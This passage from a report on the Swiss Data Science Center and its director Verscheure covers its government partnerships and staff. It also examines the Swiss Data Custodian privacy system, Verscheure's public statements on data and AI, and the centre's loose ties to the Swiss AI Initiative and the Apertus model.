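The SDSC began to take on a larger role in government well before it had national status. On 25 March 2021 the Federal Statistical Office's *Competence centre for data science* (2021) announced a partnership with the SDSC. The SDSC would help the office recruit data scientists for a new unit serving the whole federal administration, and would host the recruits in its laboratories while they developed their skills. The office would use Renku on a separate installation that met data-protection law and kept all data in Switzerland. The partners would also spread knowledge of data science and AI within the administration. Vetterli compared the partnership to the one between Britain's statistics office and the Alan Turing Institute, the British centre for data science.

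In February 2023, EPFL and ETH Zurich signed a framework agreement on health data with Lausanne's university hospital and the University of Lausanne. The SDSC signed a framework agreement with MeteoSwiss, the federal weather office, in November 2024, according to the centre's website. Two months later, Verscheure named MeteoSwiss and the canton of Vaud as examples of partners whose trust the centre had earned.

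### Outside assessments

Independent assessments of the SDSC as a whole are scarce. The centre wrote its main retrospective, the *2017-2025 Activity Report*, itself. The ETH Board strongly endorsed the centre by making it a national infrastructure, but the Board had also created it. Application numbers show that researchers want free expert help, but they are weak evidence of how much the finished projects achieve. The avalanche work is better evidence, since the researchers published their methods and error rates and the forecasters chose to keep using the model.

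The original plan for the SDSC included a promise to "address the fragmentation" of data and analytics in Switzerland. Ten years later, in ICTjournal's *Sabine Süsstrunk, Conseil suisse de la science et EPFL* (2026), the president of the Swiss Science Council, which advises the federal government, called the country's AI infrastructure too fragmented and poorly coordinated. Süsstrunk, who is also a dean at EPFL, said that institutions risk duplicating one another's systems, and that a researcher who outgrows a local computer should be able to move to the national supercomputer without rewriting everything.

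Süsstrunk's complaint is mainly about computing resources, and it would be unfair to blame the SDSC for all of it. Universities buy their own machines, and a centre with CHF 15 million a year cannot make them coordinate. She also told ICTjournal that infrastructure includes people who can translate, for example, a historian's question into technical requirements. The SDSC provides that kind of help. But the single point of access she called for resembles the Insights Factory of 2017, and the centre has delivered less on that part of its plan.

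### Verscheure's current posts and colleagues

The "Alumni" label on Verscheure's SDSC profile is almost certainly a mistake. It was already there in February 2026, when EPFL's *Organisation Chart 2026* (2026) listed him as executive director. On 5 December 2026, the biography on the Swiss Data Science Center's *AI Insights for Chief Executives*, a page of events and courses, said that he "directs and founded" the centre. "Founded" somewhat overstates his role, because two universities set up the centre, but he has run it from the start.

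He is also a titular professor at EPFL, a title Swiss universities give to experienced academics who do not hold a regular chair. The EPFL directory lists him as teaching in communication systems, computer science, and electrical and electronics engineering. With HEC Lausanne, the University of Lausanne's business faculty, he co-leads a programme for senior executives that combines data science with business training.

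According to The Org, Verscheure has sat on the foundation council of SWITCH since November 2019 and has worked as an expert on automated and connected vehicles for the Federal Roads Office. He is no longer on the board of Lonza, although The Org and his SDSC profile still list him as a member. Lonza announced in April 2025 that he had decided not to stand for re-election, and his term ended at the annual meeting on 9 May, after seven years (Lonza, 2025).

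As of 2025, his deputy was Guillaume Obozinski, the centre's chief data scientist, who had worked on the avalanche project. Quarteroni, head of innovation and chief transformation officer, is responsible for the work with companies and other organisations. She has a doctorate in computer science from the University of York and joined in 2019 from ELCA, a Swiss IT company, where she had helped create the AI department. Volpi, another member of the avalanche team, has led the centre's work on climate and environment since 2025.

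Pascal Frossard, with whom Verscheure wrote his first papers on video quality, also helps run the centre. EPFL's organisation chart of February 2026 places the SDSC under Stéphanie Lacour, the vice president for support to strategic initiatives. It lists Frossard in the SDSC's box without a title, and Verscheure separately as executive director. Other boxes seem to name the person in charge of each unit, so Frossard probably has overall responsibility for the SDSC within EPFL while Verscheure manages it.

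## The Swiss Data Custodian and public statements on data and AI

Many of the SDSC's partners hold data that they cannot freely share. A hospital might want a university group to study its patients' records, but once it sends a copy, it cannot take the data back or see what the researchers do with them. Deleting the names is not enough to protect patients, because a date of birth, a postcode and an admission date may together identify one person. The hospital's safest choice is not to share the records. The Swiss Data Custodian is the SDSC's attempt to let owners share such data without losing control of them.

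EPFL's author record lists *Introduction to the Swiss Data Custodian* (2019) under Verscheure's name. According to the abstract, Switzerland has plenty of digital tools, and the greatest obstacle is getting access to data that are not open, including health records, industrial data, humanitarian data and everything that Swiss residents reveal about themselves in exchange for services. The abstract cites data monopolies, regulation and a general reluctance to share as the causes.

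The abstract covers the aims but not the design, which other SDSC staff explained in two blog articles in 2020 and a white paper in 2023. In the first article, *The Swiss Data Custodian* (Ossey, 2020), Sabrina Ossey, a privacy specialist at the centre, criticised how organisations were applying the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. She thought that many services claiming to comply probably did not, and that they concentrated on collecting people's consent without assessing what harm the analysis might do.

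### The 2020 design

The second article, Fontanet (2020) in *The Swiss Data Custodian*, distinguishes the source of the data (such as a patient), the organisation that stores them, and the "consumer" who wants to analyse them. Normally the storing organisation decides who gets access. Martin Fontanet, a computer scientist on the project, described a network that would divide this power.

Data would be encrypted before leaving a person's device for a storage provider of their choice, which could not read it. A company that wanted to use the data would submit a program instead of asking for a copy. A neutral supervisory body would review the program, its purpose and any conflicts of interest. It would normally turn down a mobile phone operator that wanted health records, for example. People would receive a consent form listing each item of data and each proposed use, with a score for the privacy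 risk. If they agreed, the Custodian would run the program and send the company only the result. People could read a log of what had happened to their data, and move the data to another provider if they were unhappy.

Sending only results helps protect privacy, but results can still reveal information about individuals. If the ages of 500 patients add up to 30,000, and the total without one of them is 29,920, that patient is 80. The standard defence is differential privacy, which adds enough random noise to keep the results much the same with or without any one person's data.

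Fontanet wrote that the Custodian uses differential privacy, but his example does not fit the usual meaning of the term. In it, a company wants to know how far apart two people are without learning where they are. The Custodian adds noise to their positions. One computer subtracts the latitudes, another subtracts the longitudes, and a third combines the two differences into a distance. The company receives the noisy distance and the noise, and subtracts the noise to get the exact distance.

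Splitting up the calculation is sensible, provided the operators of the three computers do not pool what they know. But subtracting the noise from the result can give the wrong distance. Suppose the two people are 3 kilometres apart from east to west and 4 from north to south, so the distance is √(3² + 4²) = 5 kilometres. Noise that adds 1 kilometre to the east–west gap changes this to √(4² + 4²), or about 5.66, and subtracting 1 gives 4.66. Moving both people by the same random amount would avoid the error, but then there would be nothing to subtract. Noise that the company can remove hides the positions from the computers doing the work, but does not limit what the company learns.

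The plan also depended heavily on the supervisory body, but Fontanet did not explain who would appoint or fund it. He acknowledged that the Custodian could protect people only when they dealt with companies that had chosen to adopt it.

### The 2023 version, step by step

Three years later, *Privacy Protection in a Data-Driven Economy, Swiss Data Custodian White Paper* (Ossey, Fontanet and colleagues, 2023) described a more modest Custodian, which was now open-source software that an organisation could add to its existing systems. Verscheure was not among the five authors, but one was Eric Bouillet, almost certainly his former colleague from IBM.

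In this version, the data can stay with the organisation that holds them, and a contract sets the rules. The software applies the contract through attribute-based access control, basing its decisions on facts about the person asking, the data and the purpose. A simpler system might just check a list of approved users.

Suppose a hospital agrees to let a university group study whether doctors repeat blood tests unnecessarily. The process would go roughly like this:

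1. The hospital and the group fill in a contract template. It allows members of the group to see blood-test results and dates, without names or addresses, for this study only and for one year.
2. They check the contract against data-protection law and sign it digitally. The software extracts the access rules from it.
3. A researcher asks for the results. The request includes the researcher's identity, the data wanted and the purpose.
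4. The software compares the request with the rules. If it needs another fact, such as whether the researcher still belongs to the group, it looks this up in an authorised source, perhaps the university's staff register.
5. The software allows or refuses access, and records both the request and the decision.

A request for patients' addresses would fail at step 4, and so would one from a researcher who had left for an insurance company. If the hospital cancelled the contract, all later requests would fail. The software can also handle agreements with individuals, so patients could give their own consent, withdraw it, and see who had used their data and why.

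The main weakness comes after approval. *Security and Infrastructure in the LUCID Project*, a set of slides by SDSC specialists Fontanet and Matthey-Doret, lists sending the data to the recipient as the last step, whereas the 2020 design would have sent only results. Once the researchers have a copy, cancelling the contract does not remove it. The hospital could make them work inside a secure computing environment, but the environment would then provide that protection instead of the Custodian.

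The hospital must therefore trust the researchers to use the data only for the agreed study. Patients must trust the hospital, which still has the original records and could release them by another route. Everyone must trust whoever runs the software, since a dishonest operator could let a request through or leave it out of the log. The researchers depend on the hospital to supply complete and accurate data.

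The log is also sensitive, because a record that a cancer specialist had opened someone's file could reveal the illness even if the file stayed secret. Verscheure's IBM study of encrypted phone calls had similarly shown how much an outsider can learn without hearing the conversation.

Some safeguards were not yet in place in 2023. The white paper lists an automatic check of contracts against privacy law as future work, so step 2 presumably relied on people with legal knowledge. Encrypting data as the software releases them was also only planned.

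### Trials and later development

The SDSC tried the Custodian in at least two settings, including elite sport, where it connected the software to an existing health-data platform. Doctors and other health professionals could request an athlete's data, and the athlete could grant or withdraw permission and follow what they did. The white paper does not name the platform or give the number of athletes.

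The other trial was in LUCID, a project to build a national registry on the quality of care in Swiss university hospitals. LUCID focuses on treatments that bring patients little or no benefit, which Fontanet and Matthey-Doret put at about 20% of health spending. The Custodian controlled access to software packages rather than patients' records. The project's existing package store could not set detailed enough rules about who could download what, and some packages might contain security flaws.

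In a video demonstration, the Custodian blocked a user from downloading a package, allowed the download after the user signed a contract, and blocked the user again after the contract was cancelled. This tested the mechanism in a hospital project, but with much less at stake than with a request for medical records. The slides end with a design for a larger installation and a request for feedback, so the system was probably still being tested.

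There is little sign of wider use. The Swiss Data Science Center's web page *Swiss Data Custodian* offers the white paper and the code but names no organisation that uses the software. The Swiss Data Custodian documentation still describes the project as "under active development", but Ossey left the centre in August 2024. The centre's profile page *Martin Fontanet* also labels Fontanet as "Alumni", but this is weak evidence that he left, because Verscheure's own profile has the same label.

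The Custodian most likely became working software and went through a few trials before progress slowed. The national network of 2020, which would have given citizens their own encrypted data spaces, does not seem to have been built.

### Verscheure's public statements

Verscheure has spoken publicly about data and AI several times, but few of his own words are on record. Avis d'experts, an archive of media appearances by Swiss academics, lists four contributions between 2018 and 2020. The other entries in the table come from news reports and the SDSC.

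| Date | Setting | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 29 March 2018 | Media appearance | "When the police guess the crime" |
| 21 November 2018 | Discussion with three other academics | "Artificial intelligence will change the world" |
| 13 February 2019 | The programme *Forum*, with Philippe Cudré-Mauroux of the University of Fribourg | The Data Custodian as an academic data-protection project |
| 2 June 2020 | Discussion with Solange Ghernaouti of the University of Lausanne | "Personal data: companies know everything about you" |
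| 22 November 2024 | Media event in Lausanne | The SDSC's move to Biopôle and its help for companies |
| 12 January 2026 | Interview with *Feuille des Avis Officielles*, a Vaud gazette | The new office at Biopôle |

The archive lists titles, dates and participants, which show Verscheure's subjects but not his opinions. The title about police suggests predictive policing, the use of data to forecast where crimes will happen or who will commit them. The phrase "companies know everything about you" may well be an editor's wording, so it can't be treated as a quotation from Verscheure.

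In June 2019 the Lausanne newspaper 24 heures published an article that was presumably about the Custodian. The SDSC lists it in English as *Switzerland wants to build a safe for data* (2019).

At the event in November 2024, Verscheure said that one of the centre's goals was to give companies the skills to develop a data strategy. He compared this to "coaching" in how to collect, manage and analyse data, according to *National data research center expands presence in the canton of Vaud* (2024), a news agency report carried by The Swiss Times. The same report includes an estimate by the presidents of EPFL and ETH Zurich that the digital transition and generative AI will affect about two-thirds of jobs.

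His longest direct quotation on AI is one sentence in Switzerland Innovation's undated article *SDSC BOOSTS AI INNOVATION FROM NEW HQ AT BIOPÔLE*. He called data science and AI "pivotal in the digital transformation of society" and said that working with the canton of Vaud allowed the centre to put this vision into practice. The remark is standard for a partnership launch and gives little idea of what he thinks AI should or should not do.

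In its summary of the January 2026 interview, the Swiss Data Science Center said it wanted to connect with small and medium-sized firms and guide meaningful projects. This fits what Verscheure said in 2024, but the wording is the centre's.

Other people at the SDSC have dealt with AI more directly. *Generative AI* (Quarteroni and Lefebvre, 2023) discusses how tools such as ChatGPT work, how organisations can use them and what the risks are. In her 2026 interview with kmu.admin.ch, Silvia Quarteroni said that the biggest mistake a company can make is to assume that AI does not concern it. The criticism of "surveillance society" in the first Custodian article is Ossey's. Verscheure may agree with these views, but he is not known to have expressed them publicly.

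There is no known statement by Verscheure on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), catastrophic risk from AI, or how governments should regulate generative AI. The 2018 discussion may have touched on such questions, but this is not clear from its title. The abstract of the 2019 Custodian paper comes closest to addressing digital sovereignty. It refers to a need to "regain control and sovereignty over our data", but concerns people's control over their data more than a country's ability to build its own AI.

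### The Swiss AI Initiative and Apertus

Switzerland is building its own AI through the Swiss AI Initiative, a large public research programme on large AI models. The AI centres of EPFL and ETH Zurich lead it through their joint Swiss National AI Institute. Its best-known product is Apertus, an open language model released in September 2025. The researchers trained it on Alps, the supercomputer at CSCS, and published its training data and code. *Apertus partners with Proton's Lumo AI assistant* (Anchisi, 2026) reports that the Swiss technology company Proton began adding version 1.5 of Apertus to its AI assistant, Lumo, in September 2026.

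The SDSC is loosely connected to the wider programme. The EPFL AI Center's launch announcement, *Joint initiative for trustworthy AI*, said that the two AI centres would work closely together "along with the Swiss Data Science Center". *Swiss Universities Launch National AI Institute to Boost Research*, a summary on the news site Quantum Zeitgeist, also names the SDSC as a collaborator of the institute. Neither describes the SDSC's role.

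The SDSC has no documented role in Apertus itself. The technical report, *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), lists ten affiliations, including CSCS, several universities and a law firm, but not the SDSC. Verscheure is not in the core team or among the project's leaders and advisers. The EPFL AI Center's partner page, *Advancing AI*, credits CSCS with helping to develop Apertus, but describes the SDSC only as a partner in interdisciplinary research and applied data science.

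This does not rule out a contribution by SDSC staff, who could be listed in the technical report under EPFL or ETH Zurich. Pascal Frossard, who also helps run the SDSC, is another possible link, because Quantum Zeitgeist names him among the institute's key researchers. But he is also an EPFL researcher, so his involvement does not show that the SDSC or Verscheure worked on the model.
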